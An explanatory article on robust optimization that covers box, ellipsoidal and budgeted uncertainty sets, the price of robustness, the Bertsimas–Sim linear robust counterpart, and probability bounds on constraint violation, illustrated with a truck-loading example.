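# The price of robustness and budgeted uncertainty sets

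## What is an uncertainty set, and what does a robust solution guarantee?

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems with uncertain data. The analyst picks a set of values that the data might take, then looks for the best decision that satisfies every constraint for every value in the set. Robust control applies the same rule to machines and processes controlled over time. Engineers and planners have used these methods for load-bearing structures, antennas, production plans and investment portfolios. In all these applications, a larger set protects against more possibilities but leaves fewer decisions to choose from.

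### An uncertain constraint

A truck may carry 5,000 kg. The crates waiting at the depot bear labels of 50 kg each, and the depot's scales are good to within 5 kg. The loader wants as many crates aboard as the limit allows. Let x_j equal 1 if crate j goes aboard and 0 if it stays behind, let a_j be its true weight, and let b be the limit. The constraint is

a_1x_1 + … + a_nx_n ≤ b,

and it is uncertain because nobody knows the true weights at the moment of loading.

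The *nominal problem* puts the expected value, here the label, in place of each uncertain number. Its answer is 100 crates. The *uncertainty set*, U for short, is the collection of weight lists against which the load must be safe, and the *robust counterpart* is the problem in which the constraint must hold for every list in U. A load that is safe for the heaviest list is safe for all of them, so the robust counterpart comes down to

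(nominal weight) + (largest excess weight over U) ≤ b.

The second term is the *protection level*, the slack that the constraint must keep to survive the worst case in the set.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) bases this definition on three assumptions. The decision maker must choose before the actual data are known. The constraints are hard, so even a small violation is unacceptable while the data stay in U. The decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data lie in U, so the guarantee does not cover data outside it.

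An alternative is to give the weights a probability distribution and require only that the load be safe with, say, 99.9% probability. Ben-Tal and colleagues object that many problems have no such distribution, since a particular production plan has fixed coefficients that are measured imperfectly rather than drawn repeatedly. The probabilistic approach can also take much longer to compute. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) weighed expected return against the probability of a loss for a portfolio of ten risky assets. Eight exact probabilistic problems took about 5.2 hours to solve, while 600 robust versions took a little under ten minutes. Bertsimas and colleagues note that, as a rough rule, a bigger uncertainty set lowers both the return and the probability of loss.

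### How nominal solutions fail

One hundred crates of 50 kg fill the limit exactly. The truck is overloaded whenever the errors sum to more than zero, which happens on about half of all trips if the scales err equally in both directions. Optimized solutions often have this problem because the best value usually lies right at the constraints, and an optimizer leaves no slack there unless someone builds it into the model.

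Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined how much this matters in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection used to benchmark solvers. According to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, they treated coefficients as exact if they appeared in an equality constraint or were simple fractions with a denominator of at most 100. They randomly perturbed the remaining coefficients by 0.01%, because numbers such as 8.598819 look like measurements. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. Ben-Tal and colleagues add that the violation exceeded 100% in six of those 13.

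One constraint of a problem named PILOT4 makes the mechanism visible. At the nominal solution its seven uncertain terms sum to about −104,935, and one exact term contributes about 104,958. What remains is 23.39, just the amount that the constraint requires. An error of 0.1% in each of the seven terms, all in the harmful direction, moves the total by 104.9, or some 450% of the requirement. With independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the constraint failed in half of 1,000 trials, and in 18% of them it fell short by more than 150%. (The 2002 survey prints 0.01% for this constraint, but only 0.1% reproduces the figures.)

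Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then replaced the fragile solutions with robust ones. At an uncertainty of 0.1%, the robust solutions lost no more than 1% of the objective value in any problem. The study measures sensitivity to errors that the two researchers inferred from the look of the numbers, and they did not observe any real plan failing. In about one in seven of the problems in this collection, an error too small for most planners to worry about would ruin the nominal solution.

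### Boxes and ellipsoids

Soyster gave the earliest method of this kind in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973). He let each column of the constraint matrix (all the coefficients that multiply one decision variable) range over its own convex set and required the constraints to hold for every combination of columns. When the decision variables cannot be negative, the result is still an ordinary linear program, with every coefficient at its largest possible value.

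The simplest set of this type is the *box*, in which each uncertain number can take any value in its own interval, regardless of the others. If â_j is the half-width of the interval for crate j, the protection level is â_1x_1 + … + â_nx_n. The loader counts every crate as 55 kg, so 90 fit.

*Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* calls Soyster's case "extremely conservative" because every entry in the matrix takes its worst value at once. If the weighing errors are independent, ninety crates are extremely unlikely to all be 5 kg too heavy. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) developed robust convex optimization with a rounder set, the ellipsoid, that leaves out such unlikely combinations.

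Write the true weight as a_j = ā_j + â_jζ_j, where ā_j is the label and ζ_j is the error in units of the half-width. The *ellipsoidal set* admits all lists of errors with

ζ_1² + … + ζ_n² ≤ Ω².

A few crates may be far off, or many may be slightly off, but a large load cannot have every crate at its extreme together. The largest excess weight over this set is

Ω √(â_1²x_1² + … + â_n²x_n²).

For n identical crates this grows with √n, whereas the protection level of the box grows with n.

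The radius Ω can also be interpreted probabilistically. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski reach the same kind of formula from statistics by treating the total weight as a random number with a mean and a standard deviation. A planner who is willing to ignore excesses of more than Ω standard deviations adds Ω standard deviations to the mean. For normally distributed errors, the probability of a violation is then at most exp(−Ω²/2). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of bounded random variables, gives the same bound for independent errors that average zero and stay within their half-widths, with the half-widths in place of the standard deviations. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that this interpretation is legitimate only where there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that their distribution has a "light tail", meaning that extreme values are very rare.

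| Uncertainty set | Weight to allow for n crates (kg) | Largest load | Crates given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal problem) | 50n | 100 | 0 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 3.72 (violation at most 1 in 1,000) | 50n + 18.6√n | 96 | 4 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 5.24 (about 1 in a million) | 50n + 26.2√n | 94 | 6 |
| Box | 55n | 90 | 10 |

Another option, the budgeted set, limits how many crates may be far off together.

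The shape of the set also matters in engineering problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna of 40 concentric rings and tried to minimize its sensitivity in unwanted directions. Without errors in the ring settings, the nominal design reached a level of 0.018. When they varied the settings at random by up to 0.1%, the level rose to between 97 and 536, which made the design useless. Under the same errors, the level stayed at about 0.110 for the robust design over a box and about 0.065 for the one over an ellipsoid. Both designs stayed close to those levels when the errors were twenty times larger, although the ellipsoidal design then violated a constraint slightly (by 0.009) in the worst of 100 samples.

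### The price of robustness and conservatism

The last column of the table gives the *price of robustness*, which is the objective value given up, relative to the nominal optimum, in return for protection. Ben-Tal and colleagues calculate it for a drug manufacturer that can extract an active agent from two raw materials. The agent's content varies by 0.5% in one material and by 2% in the other. Under the nominal plan, the company buys only the more variable material, which is very slightly cheaper per gram of agent, for a projected profit of $8,820. If the content turns out low, the company must cut output, and the profit drops by 21% to $6,929. Under the robust plan, the company buys only the steadier material and earns $8,295 for any content within those ranges, so the price of robustness is just under 6%. Adding a safety margin to the nominal plan would not have changed which material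 the company buys, as the robust plan does.

*Conservatism* is the part of the price of robustness, or lost performance, that comes from guarding against cases that cannot occur or are too unlikely to need protection under the stated risk target. If the loader accepts one overload in 1,000 trips and the weighing errors are independent, limiting the load to 96 crates gives enough protection, and the six further crates left behind under the box set are conservatism. If the loader accepts no overload and all the crates could weigh 55 kg at once, leaving those six crates behind is necessary.

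A solution can also be conservative because of approximations in the calculation. Suppose the loader keeps the box of 45 to 55 kg but rounds 55 up to 60 to make the sum easier. Only 83 crates go aboard instead of 90, and the difference is due entirely to the rounding. Larger problems require such approximations because the exact robust counterpart is computationally intractable for many nonlinear constraints. Analysts then solve a *safe approximation*, a problem whose every solution satisfies the exact robust counterpart. The approximation also rules out some safe decisions.

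Ben-Tal and Nemirovski measure this looseness by a factor α, such that any decision the approximation rejects would actually fail if the uncertainty set were α times as large. For convex quadratic constraints, the approximation is exact (α = 1) when the set is a single ellipsoid, and α is at most π/2, about 1.57, when it is a box. For intersections of many ellipsoids, the bound grows slowly and stays below 6.1 even for enormous problems. A better algorithm removes this looseness without reducing protection. Shrinking the uncertainty set instead would give up protection against the excluded cases, which requires evidence that those cases can be ignored.

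Fixing every decision before seeing any of the data can also make a robust problem infeasible. In an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, two uncertain coefficients, in two different constraints, always add up to 2, and each lies between ½ and 3/2. For every allowed pair of values, some decision is feasible. The robust counterpart has no feasible decision, because a single decision would have to satisfy both constraints with their coefficients at ½, even though the two coefficients can never both be ½. More precise calculation does not help, but *recourse* does, because it allows some decisions to wait until part of the data is known.

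### Soundness and coverage

A method is *sound* if, whenever it classifies a system as safe, the property holds in every case that its model and uncertainty set allow. The rule of 55 kg per crate is sound because ninety crates of at most 55 kg each weigh at most 4,950 kg in total. *Coverage* is the separate claim that the real values lie inside the set. Establishing coverage requires evidence about the scales, the crates and what happens to the crates between weighing and departure, because no calculation over the set can establish it.

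Suppose each crate weighs the 50 kg on its label when it is weighed, but rain then adds 6 kg of water to it. The ninety crates now weigh 5,040 kg and overload the truck. The proof is still correct, because it covered only crates of up to 55 kg, and these weigh 56 kg.

For an ellipsoid, the probability bound does not depend on how often the set contains the real data. If the weighing errors spread evenly over the range of ±5 kg, the squared errors of 96 crates, measured in units of 5 kg, add up to about 32 on average, while Ω² is only 13.8. The real weights therefore lie outside the ellipsoid on almost every trip, but the load is still safe with the stated probability because overweight and underweight crates offset each other in the total. Ben-Tal and colleagues regard this as a great advantage, since such a set is far less conservative than one large enough to contain the data with 99.9%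 probability. However, the guarantee depends on the error model: the figure of one in 1,000 holds only for independent errors. Rain is a *common cause*, one factor that makes many quantities deviate at the same time. If it adds three kilograms of water to each crate, every crate stays within its interval, but 96 crates of 53 kg weigh 5,088 kg.

Ben-Tal and colleagues also propose a partial remedy for poor coverage, the *globalized robust counterpart*. It still requires every constraint to hold throughout U, but outside U it allows violations no larger than a fixed multiple of the distance from U. A slightly wet load would then be at most slightly too heavy, though the analyst still has to decide how much excess weight to tolerate per kilogram of water.

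Enlarging U also improves coverage, but a large enough set leaves no useful solution. If U allows any one crate, whatever its position, to weigh 5,001 kg, the only provably safe load is an empty truck. This is a *vacuous guarantee*, a true bound too loose to permit any useful action or to rule out any harm. The ellipsoidal bound is also vacuous at Ω = 0, where exp(−Ω²/2) equals 1, so the probability of an overload is at most 100%.

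## How does a budget of uncertainty work?

The ellipsoid's protection level contains a square root, so the robust counterpart is no longer a linear program. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed a set that is also less conservative than the box but keeps the program linear. It limits the sum of the errors rather than the sum of their squares, as the ellipsoid does.

### The budgeted set

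As in the box, each uncertain coefficient stays in its own interval, so its error ζ_j, measured in half-widths of that interval, lies between −1 and 1. The analyst chooses a number Γ, the *budget*, between 0 and n, the number of uncertain coefficients in the constraint. The solution must satisfy the constraint in every case where ⌊Γ⌋ coefficients (Γ rounded down) take their worst values and one more moves by the remaining fraction of its half-width. With Γ = 2.5, two coefficients may take their worst values and a third may move halfway to its worst value.

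As a formula, the set contains all lists of errors with

|ζ_1| + … + |ζ_n| ≤ Γ and every |ζ_j| ≤ 1.

The uncertainty set includes cases where many coefficients are slightly off. With Γ = 2, for example, four coefficients may each be off by half of its maximum deviation. Including these cases does not make the constraint stricter. The constraint is linear in the errors, so its worst case is at a corner of the set, where as few coefficients as possible use up the whole budget.

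At Γ = 0 every error must be zero, which gives the nominal problem. At Γ = n the limit on the sum never binds, so the uncertainty set is the full box, as in Soyster's method. Values in between give intermediate protection, and each constraint can have its own budget. The analyst can turn an uncertain objective into an uncertain constraint by maximizing a new variable that must be at most the objective.

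For the truck, where every crate has the same half-width of 5 kg, a budget of Γ requires 5Γ kg of slack. A budget of 40 leaves room for 96 crates and a budget of 60 for 94, while the full budget gives the same 90 crates as the box. A budget of 40 covers 40 crates that weigh 55 kg instead of 50, but it can also be spread over all 96, since a crate that is 1 kg too heavy uses only a fifth of a unit. Underweight crates use none of the budget because they lighten the load. If the weighing errors are spread evenly over ±5 kg, 96 crates use about 24 units on an average trip.

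### The protection function

The slack that a constraint needs depends on the decision x as well as on Γ. Bertsimas and Sim write it as a *protection function*, β(x, Γ). For a given x, coefficient j can add at most â_j|x_j| to the total, which is its half-width times the absolute value of its decision variable. β(x, Γ) is the sum of the ⌊Γ⌋ largest of these numbers, plus Γ − ⌊Γ⌋ times the next largest.

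Suppose four coefficients can add 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Budget Γ | Calculation | Protection β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4 + ½ × 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4 + 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 10 |

The first unit of budget requires 4 units of slack and the last requires only 1, because the budget covers the largest deviations first. Cutting the budget from 4 to 2 halves the number of permitted deviations but frees only 30% of the slack. A budget saves little slack when a few coefficients dominate the constraint and the most when many coefficients matter about equally.

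### The linear robust counterpart

The robust constraint is

ā_1x_1 + … + ā_nx_n + β(x, Γ) ≤ b.

A solver cannot use it in this form because the sorted order depends on x, which the solver has yet to find. Writing an ordinary constraint for each possible group of deviating coefficients would be correct but impractical, because with 100 crates and a budget of 40 there are more than 10²⁸ such groups. Bertsimas and Sim avoid listing the groups by using a three-step argument that also works for many other uncertainty sets.

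First, they write the protection function as a small linear program. Hold x fixed and let u_j be the fraction of its half-width by which coefficient j deviates. Then β(x, Γ) is the answer to

maximize â_1|x_1|u_1 + … + â_n|x_n|u_n
subject to u_1 + … + u_n ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ u_j ≤ 1.

The best choice sets u_j = 1 for the largest terms and gives any leftover fraction to the next largest, as in the hand calculation.

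The second step replaces this program with its *dual*. Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with one variable for each limit in the original. Let z belong to the limit Γ and p_j to the limit u_j ≤ 1. The dual is

minimize Γz + p_1 + … + p_n
subject to z + p_j ≥ â_j|x_j| for every j, with z and all p_j at least 0.

Any z and p_j that satisfy these conditions give an upper bound on the protection needed. Each term â_j|x_j|u_j is at most (z + p_j)u_j, and the terms sum to at most Γz + p_1 + … + p_n, since the u_j add up to no more than Γ and none exceeds 1. By strong duality, a standard theorem, the smallest such bound equals the maximum, so the replacement is exact. For the deviations 4, 3, 2 and 1 with Γ = 1.5, setting z = 3, p_1 = 1 and all other p_j = 0 gives 4.5 + 1 = 5.5, the same value as in the table.

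Finally, the dual expression takes the place of β in the robust constraint. The word "minimize" can now go. If the nominal total plus the smallest bound is at most b, then some z and p_j make the constraint true, and if any z and p_j make it true, the smallest bound does too. The solver can therefore choose z and p_j along with x. (The original maximum would not allow this, because a solver free to choose the u_j would set them all to zero.) The robust counterpart of one constraint is

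ā_1x_1 + … + ā_nx_n + Γz + p_1 + … + p_n ≤ b,
z + p_j ≥ â_jy_j for every j,
−y_j ≤ x_j ≤ y_j for every j,
with z, p_j and y_j all at least 0.

The variable y_j stands in for |x_j|, and problems whose decisions cannot be negative do not need it.

For a problem with v decision variables, m constraints and k uncertain coefficients, the budgeted version has 2v + m + k variables and the same number of constraints, not counting simple bounds, according to MIT's lecture notes on robust optimization (2009). (The preprint by Bertsimas and Sim gives smaller numbers, but a count of the formulation above agrees with the lecture notes.) Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's formulation, which combines a box with an ellipsoid, has v + 2k variables and m + 2k constraints. The budgeted version is similar in size and stays linear. It also preserves sparsity, meaning that a constraint that involved few of the decision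 variables still involves few, which matters for the speed of large solvers.

An analyst can also use z to find how much slightly more protection would lower the optimal value, without solving the problem again. Bertsimas and Sim show that if the linear program has unique primal and dual solutions, a small increase in Γ lowers the optimal value at a rate of z times the value of one more unit of b. On the truck, z is 5 kg and each kilogram of capacity is worth a fiftieth of a crate, so one more unit of budget lowers the optimal value by a tenth of a crate.

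### Integer decisions

The derivation applies duality only to the inner program, with x held fixed, so the u_j must be continuous but x need not be. If the original problem requires some decisions to be whole numbers, such as 1 for taking a crate and 0 for leaving it, the robust version keeps that requirement and adds only continuous variables and linear constraints. It is therefore still an integer linear program, and the same software can solve it. An ellipsoidal uncertainty set would add a nonlinear constraint, which Bertsimas and Sim consider particularly unattractive for discrete problems.

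"The Price of Robustness" tested the method on a loading problem with 200 items of uncertain weight, each either taken whole or left behind. On a Pentium II, a personal computer of the time, a commercial solver took between 0.05 and 50 seconds to find the exact optimum, depending on the problem. Integer programs can still be very hard to solve, because a budget does not remove the difficulty of the nominal problem.

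### Uncertain costs in combinatorial problems

Solving a combinatorial problem means finding the best choice from a finite but often enormous collection, such as the quickest route through a road network. Bertsimas and Sim (2003) showed in *Robust Discrete Optimization* that if only the costs are uncertain and each decision is a 0 or a 1, the robust version can be solved by running a solver for the nominal problem n + 1 times, where n is the number of variables.

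Let c_j be the usual cost of item j and d_j the most by which it can rise, and suppose that at most Γ costs rise together. For a fixed z, the cheapest p_j allowed in the dual is d_jx_j − z, or zero if that is negative. Because x_j is 0 or 1, this equals max(d_j − z, 0) times x_j. The worst-case cost of a choice x is then the smallest value, over all z ≥ 0, of

Γz + [c_1 + max(d_1 − z, 0)]x_1 + … + [c_n + max(d_n − z, 0)]x_n.

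With z fixed, Γz is a constant, so finding the best x is a nominal problem with adjusted costs. For any given x, the expression is piecewise linear in z, with breakpoints only at d_1, …, d_n, so its minimum occurs at one of those values or at zero. Solving the nominal problem for each of these n + 1 values, adding Γz, and keeping the solution with the lowest total gives the robust optimum.

Suppose a driver can take either a highway, which takes 20 minutes and can be delayed by 12, or three streets in a row, each of which takes 8 minutes and can be delayed by 4. Let Γ = 1, so that at most one road is delayed. With four roads, there are at most five values of z to try, but the three streets share the same d_j, so only three values are needed.

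| z | Γz | Highway, adjusted | Streets, adjusted | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 32 |

The smallest total is 28 minutes, using the streets. This matches a direct calculation, in which one delay brings the streets to 28 minutes and the highway to 32. At Γ = 3 the highway is the best route again, because three delays bring the streets to 36 minutes, while the highway can have only one delay and stays at 32.

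*A Note on the Bertsimas & Sim Algorithm for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, by Álvarez-Miranda, Ljubić and Toth, improves on the original result. The formula itself shows one way to reduce the number of problems. At most Γ items have a d_j above the (Γ + 1)-th largest, so each unit that z rises past that value adds Γ to the total and subtracts at most Γ. The analyst can therefore skip all larger values of z, which leaves n − Γ + 1 problems. In the driver's case, this removes the row for z = 12.

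The robust problem therefore has a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm whenever the nominal problem does, as shortest-path, minimum spanning tree and assignment problems do. For hard problems, Bertsimas and Sim show that if an algorithm is guaranteed to come within some factor of the optimum on the nominal problem, the robust problem can be approximated within the same factor. Other uncertainty sets lack this property. If the analyst lists possible scenarios instead, the robust shortest-path problem is NP-hard with only two of them, which means that no known algorithm solves all its cases efficiently. Ilyina (2017), in *Combinatorial Optimization under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty*, notes that ellipsoids can also make typical combinatorial problems much harder than their linear versions.

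The reduction does not work for uncertain constraints, which need the integer program described above. It also fails when a decision can take values between 0 and 1, such as the amount of goods sent along a road, because p_j is then no longer a multiple of x_j. For such network flows, the MIT lecture notes describe a search over z that solves a series of ordinary flow problems. The number of problems grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

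### Budgets compared with ellipsoids

To compare the two sets fairly, Bertsimas and Sim set Γ = Ω√n, which gives both the same simple upper bound on the violation probability. They then compare the slack each set requires. For n identical crates, both require Γ half-widths. The results differ when there are four deviations of 4, 3, 2 and 1. At Γ = 2 (so Ω = 1), the budget requires 7 and the ellipsoid √30, about 5.5. At Γ = 4, the budget requires 10, which is the most that all four coefficients can add together, and the ellipsoid requires about 11.

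The budgeted set compares worst with the ellipsoid when exactly Γ of the n coefficients matter, all equally, and the rest contribute nothing. It then requires n^(1/4)/√Ω times as much slack. With 10,000 coefficients and Ω = 4, the budget is 400. If 400 coefficients can each add 1 and the others nothing, the budgeted set requires slack of 400 and the ellipsoid 80, a factor of five. Much of this gap arises because the budget was sized for 10,000 active coefficients. An analyst who knew in advance which 400 would matter could apply the same rule to those alone, choose Γ = 80 and need no more slack than the ellipsoid. Often nobody knows this in advance, because the optimization determines which variables are zero.

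Conversely, the ellipsoid can require more slack than the budget, by a factor of at most √(1 + Ω²), which does not grow with n. This happens when one coefficient dominates, because a plain ellipsoid lets a single coefficient's error go far beyond its interval. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prevent such errors by combining the ellipsoid with a box, but Bertsimas and Sim used the plain ellipsoid in this comparison.

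For an average case, Bertsimas and Sim let each coefficient's largest contribution be a random number between 0 and 1. Both protection levels then grow in proportion to √n, but working out the constants shows that for large n the budget requires about √3, or 1.7, times as much slack. Bertsimas and Sim call their discussion "inconclusive" because it is unclear whether the worst or the average case is more relevant, and they regard computation on real problems as the ultimate test.

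Bertsimas and colleagues later compared the budgeted set with the ellipsoid in a ten-asset portfolio problem. The budgeted set usually gave more conservative allocations, with a worse balance between expected return and the probability of a loss. The researchers then repeated the exercise after randomly changing every past return by up to 1%, 2% or 5%. The results for the budgeted set hardly changed, while those for the ellipsoid changed substantially at 2% and 5%. The extra caution gave some protection against errors in the data that defined the set.

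The budgeted set did worse in a test on road traffic. Dokka and Goerigk (2017), in *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems*, recorded traffic speeds in Chicago every 15 minutes for a day and built a network of 1,308 road links. They computed routes between 200 random pairs of points, using six types of uncertainty set in 20 sizes each, and measured average and worst travel times. Ellipsoids performed very well overall. Budgeted sets gave a poor balance between average and worst travel times, and scaling every interval up or down gave better results. Dokka and Goerigk advise against using budgeted sets for robust shortest paths, but caution that other data could have a different structure.

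In that test, the ellipsoid included the observed correlations between links, while the budgeted set had only a separate interval for each link. Traffic on many roads slows down together at rush hour, and a limit on the number of slow roads describes this badly.

Bertsimas and Sim offer a version for such common causes, in which the budget counts underlying sources of error and each source can affect many coefficients. Suppose moisture can shift the weight of every crate by up to 3 kg, in addition to separate weighing errors of up to 5 kg. For 90 crates, moisture alone can add 270 kg, far more than any single weighing error, so the first unit of any budget must cover it. A budget of 41 then covers moisture and 40 weighing errors, and 90 crates fit on the truck instead of 96. To use this version, the analyst must identify the common source beforehand and estimate its effect on each coefficient.

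## How large must the budget be, and what does the figure assume?

If the budget Γ is smaller than the number of uncertain coefficients, the constraint may fail when more coefficients deviate than Γ allows. Bertsimas and Sim derived upper limits on the probability of such a failure. A planner can choose an acceptable probability and use these limits to work out the Γ that achieves it.

### The error model

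The calculation assumes that the errors ζ_1, …, ζ_n stay between −1 and 1, as before. It also assumes that each error is symmetric, so a deviation of a given size is equally likely in either direction, and that the errors are independent, so knowing some of them does not help predict the others. The planner does not need to know anything else about the distributions, which can differ from one coefficient to the next.

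The simplest of these bounds does not require symmetric errors. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, obtain the same bound for independent, bounded errors with a mean of zero. However, a small shift in the mean can greatly change the probability that a constraint fails. Suppose a constraint has 100 equal terms, a budget of 24.3 and no slack beyond what the budget requires, and each error is either +1 or −1. If both signs are equally likely, the constraint fails with a probability of 0.6%. If +1 has a probability of 55%, the probability of failure rises to between 6% and 7%.

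### A simple bound

The simplest result is that a robust solution violates the constraint with probability at most

exp(−Γ²/2n).

The proof has two parts. The first reduces every possible solution to one standard case. Let w_j = â_j|x_j| be the most that coefficient j can add to the total, and put the coefficients in order from the largest w_j to the smallest. For a whole-number Γ below n, the robust constraint leaves slack of at least w_1 + … + w_Γ. A violation therefore requires

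w_1ζ_1 + … + w_nζ_n > w_1 + … + w_Γ.

(If some x_j is negative, replace ζ_j with −ζ_j, which has the same distribution.) Moving the first Γ terms to the right turns them into w_j(1 − ζ_j). None of these is negative, and each w_j among them is at least w_Γ, so replacing each of those w_j with w_Γ can only make the right-hand side smaller. Dividing by w_Γ then gives

ζ_1 + … + ζ_Γ + (w_{Γ+1}/w_Γ)ζ_{Γ+1} + … + (w_n/w_Γ)ζ_n > Γ.

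The constraint can therefore be violated only if a weighted sum of the errors, with no weight above 1, exceeds Γ. If w_Γ is zero, the slack covers every coefficient whose error affects the constraint, so no violation can occur. The argument also works for a fractional budget, with a small change.

The second part limits the probability that this sum, S, exceeds Γ. By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. For any θ > 0, applying this to exp(θS) gives

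P(S ≥ Γ) ≤ exp(−θΓ) × (average of exp(θS)).

Since the errors are independent, the average of exp(θS) is the product of n averages, one for each error. By a standard result, each of these is at most exp(θ²/2), because the errors average zero and stay between −1 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). Setting θ = Γ/n minimizes this bound and gives exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

The final formula does not contain the solution x, so a planner can choose Γ before solving the problem. The calculation uses independence only once, to replace the average of a product with a product of averages. Without independence, that step and the rest of the calculation no longer hold.

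### The binomial bound

Bertsimas and Sim also give a sharper bound, based on coin tosses. Among all symmetric errors between −1 and 1, the worst for this purpose are those that always take an extreme value, +1 or −1, with equal probability. If ℓ of the n errors are +1, their sum is ℓ − (n − ℓ), which reaches Γ when ℓ is at least ν = (n + Γ)/2. With C(n, ℓ) for the number of ways to choose ℓ items from n, the violation probability is at most

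B(n, Γ) = 2⁻ⁿ [(1 − μ) C(n, ⌊ν⌋) + C(n, ⌊ν⌋ + 1) + … + C(n, n)],

where μ is the fractional part of ν. When ν is a whole number, this is simply the probability of at least ν heads in n tosses of a fair coin. Otherwise the formula interpolates between two such probabilities.

No smaller bound can hold for all symmetric errors. For 100 equal terms with errors of either +1 or −1 each, a budget just under 24 fails whenever at least 62 errors are positive. The probability of this is 1.05%, which equals B(100, 24).

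For large n, the bound is close to

1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The sum of n coin-toss errors has a standard deviation of √n and moves in steps of two, and subtracting 1 from Γ corrects for half a step. A violation probability of 1% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so the budget is about 1 + 2.33√n.

| Uncertain terms n | Budget for 1%, simple bound | Budget for 1%, binomial bound | Share of the terms, binomial bound |
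|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

The budget grows with √n because independent errors partly cancel. Going from 100 to 2,000 terms multiplies the largest possible sum by 20 but its typical size by only about 4.5. Budgets therefore help most in constraints with many uncertain coefficients. With five terms, a budget doesn't help at a 1% target, because all five errors are harmful together in one case out of 32, or about 3% of the time.

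Both bounds can be far above the actual probability of violation. In the earlier example with four coefficients that can add 4, 3, 2 and 1, a budget of 2 requires slack of 7. The simple bound is then 61% and the binomial bound is 31%. If each error is +1 or −1, only two of the 16 sign combinations add up to more than 7, so the actual probability is 12.5%.

After solving the problem, a planner can calculate another bound from the solution. Bertsimas and colleagues show that the violation probability is at most exp(−s²/2W), where s is the slack that the solution leaves at the nominal values and W is the sum of the squared w_j. For the four coefficients this gives exp(−49/60), or 44%, which is tighter than the simple bound but looser than the binomial one. Any slack beyond what the budget requires lowers the bound further, and such slack is common when decisions must be whole numbers.

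Knowing more about the errors can reduce the required budget further. If each error is symmetric and values near zero are at least as likely as values further out, the simple bound improves to exp(−3Γ²/2n). Errors that are spread evenly over their interval meet this condition. For the truck with 96 crates and a budget of 40, the chance of an overload is at most about one in 4,000 under the simple bound, one in 37,000 under the binomial bound, and one in 72 billion under the improved bound. These figures are for the same load and differ only because of the assumptions and the method of calculation.

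### Safe outside the set

As with the ellipsoid, violations can be rare even if the real values always lie outside the budgeted set. For example, if each of 100 errors is +1 or −1, their absolute values always add up to 100, far more than a budget of 24.3, but the constraint still holds at least 99% of the time.

The uncertainty set is a region around the nominal values, and the robust constraint requires the whole region to lie on the safe side of a flat boundary. Data can leave the region in many directions, but they violate the constraint only if they cross the boundary.

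Bertsimas and colleagues make this geometric argument exact for any convex set. With errors measured in half-widths, they find the largest sphere centred on the nominal values that fits inside the set. They call its radius, ρ, the *robust complexity* of the set, and the violation probability is at most exp(−ρ²/2) for independent errors. In the budgeted set, the limit on the sum of the absolute errors allows a sphere of radius Γ/√n, which gives the simple bound again. The other limit, |ζ_j| ≤ 1, would allow only a sphere of radius 1, but they prove that this limit does not weaken the guarantee if the real errors always satisfy it.

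### Many constraints

The probability that the data leave the set bounds the risk for the whole plan, because every constraint holds when the data are in the set. The budget bounds apply to one constraint at a time, so a plan with ten constraints, each failing with a probability of up to 1%, can fail somewhere with a probability of up to 10%.

The usual remedy is the *union bound*. The probability that at least one constraint fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so a planner with ten constraints can keep the total at 1% by allowing each 0.1%. For 100 uncertain terms per constraint, this raises each budget from 24.3 to about 32. With 1,000 constraints, the budget rises to about 43. The increase is modest because the tail of the binomial distribution falls quickly, and that again depends on the errors within each constraint being independent. The union bound holds even if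 the constraints tend to fail together, although it can then be much too high.

Bertsimas and colleagues tried this on a plan for up to ten production facilities serving 50 customers, where each customer's demand is uncertain by 20%. For small budgets, the ten simple bounds added up to more than 1, so they guaranteed nothing. Bounds calculated from the finished solution were much tighter, mainly because the plan left many facilities closed, and a closed facility cannot exceed its capacity.

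### One failure in a billion

Aviation uses much stricter targets than 1%. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems combined. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The union bound justifies dividing the total risk among the conditions in this way. According to the Federation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply the same rate to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

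B(n, Γ) gives the budget needed to meet the 10⁻⁹ target. With 30 terms, the probability that all the errors are harmful is 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is only just below the target. The required budget is 29.995 out of 30, so the planner gains practically nothing over the box. With fewer than 30 terms, the bound never falls as low as 10⁻⁹, and only the full box meets the target.

Longer constraints benefit more because the budget is a smaller share of their terms. To keep the probability of violation to one in a billion, the budget must be about 59.5 for 100 terms and about 269 for 2,000, or 13% of the terms. This target is ten million times stricter than 1%, but for 100 terms it requires less than two and a half times the budget.

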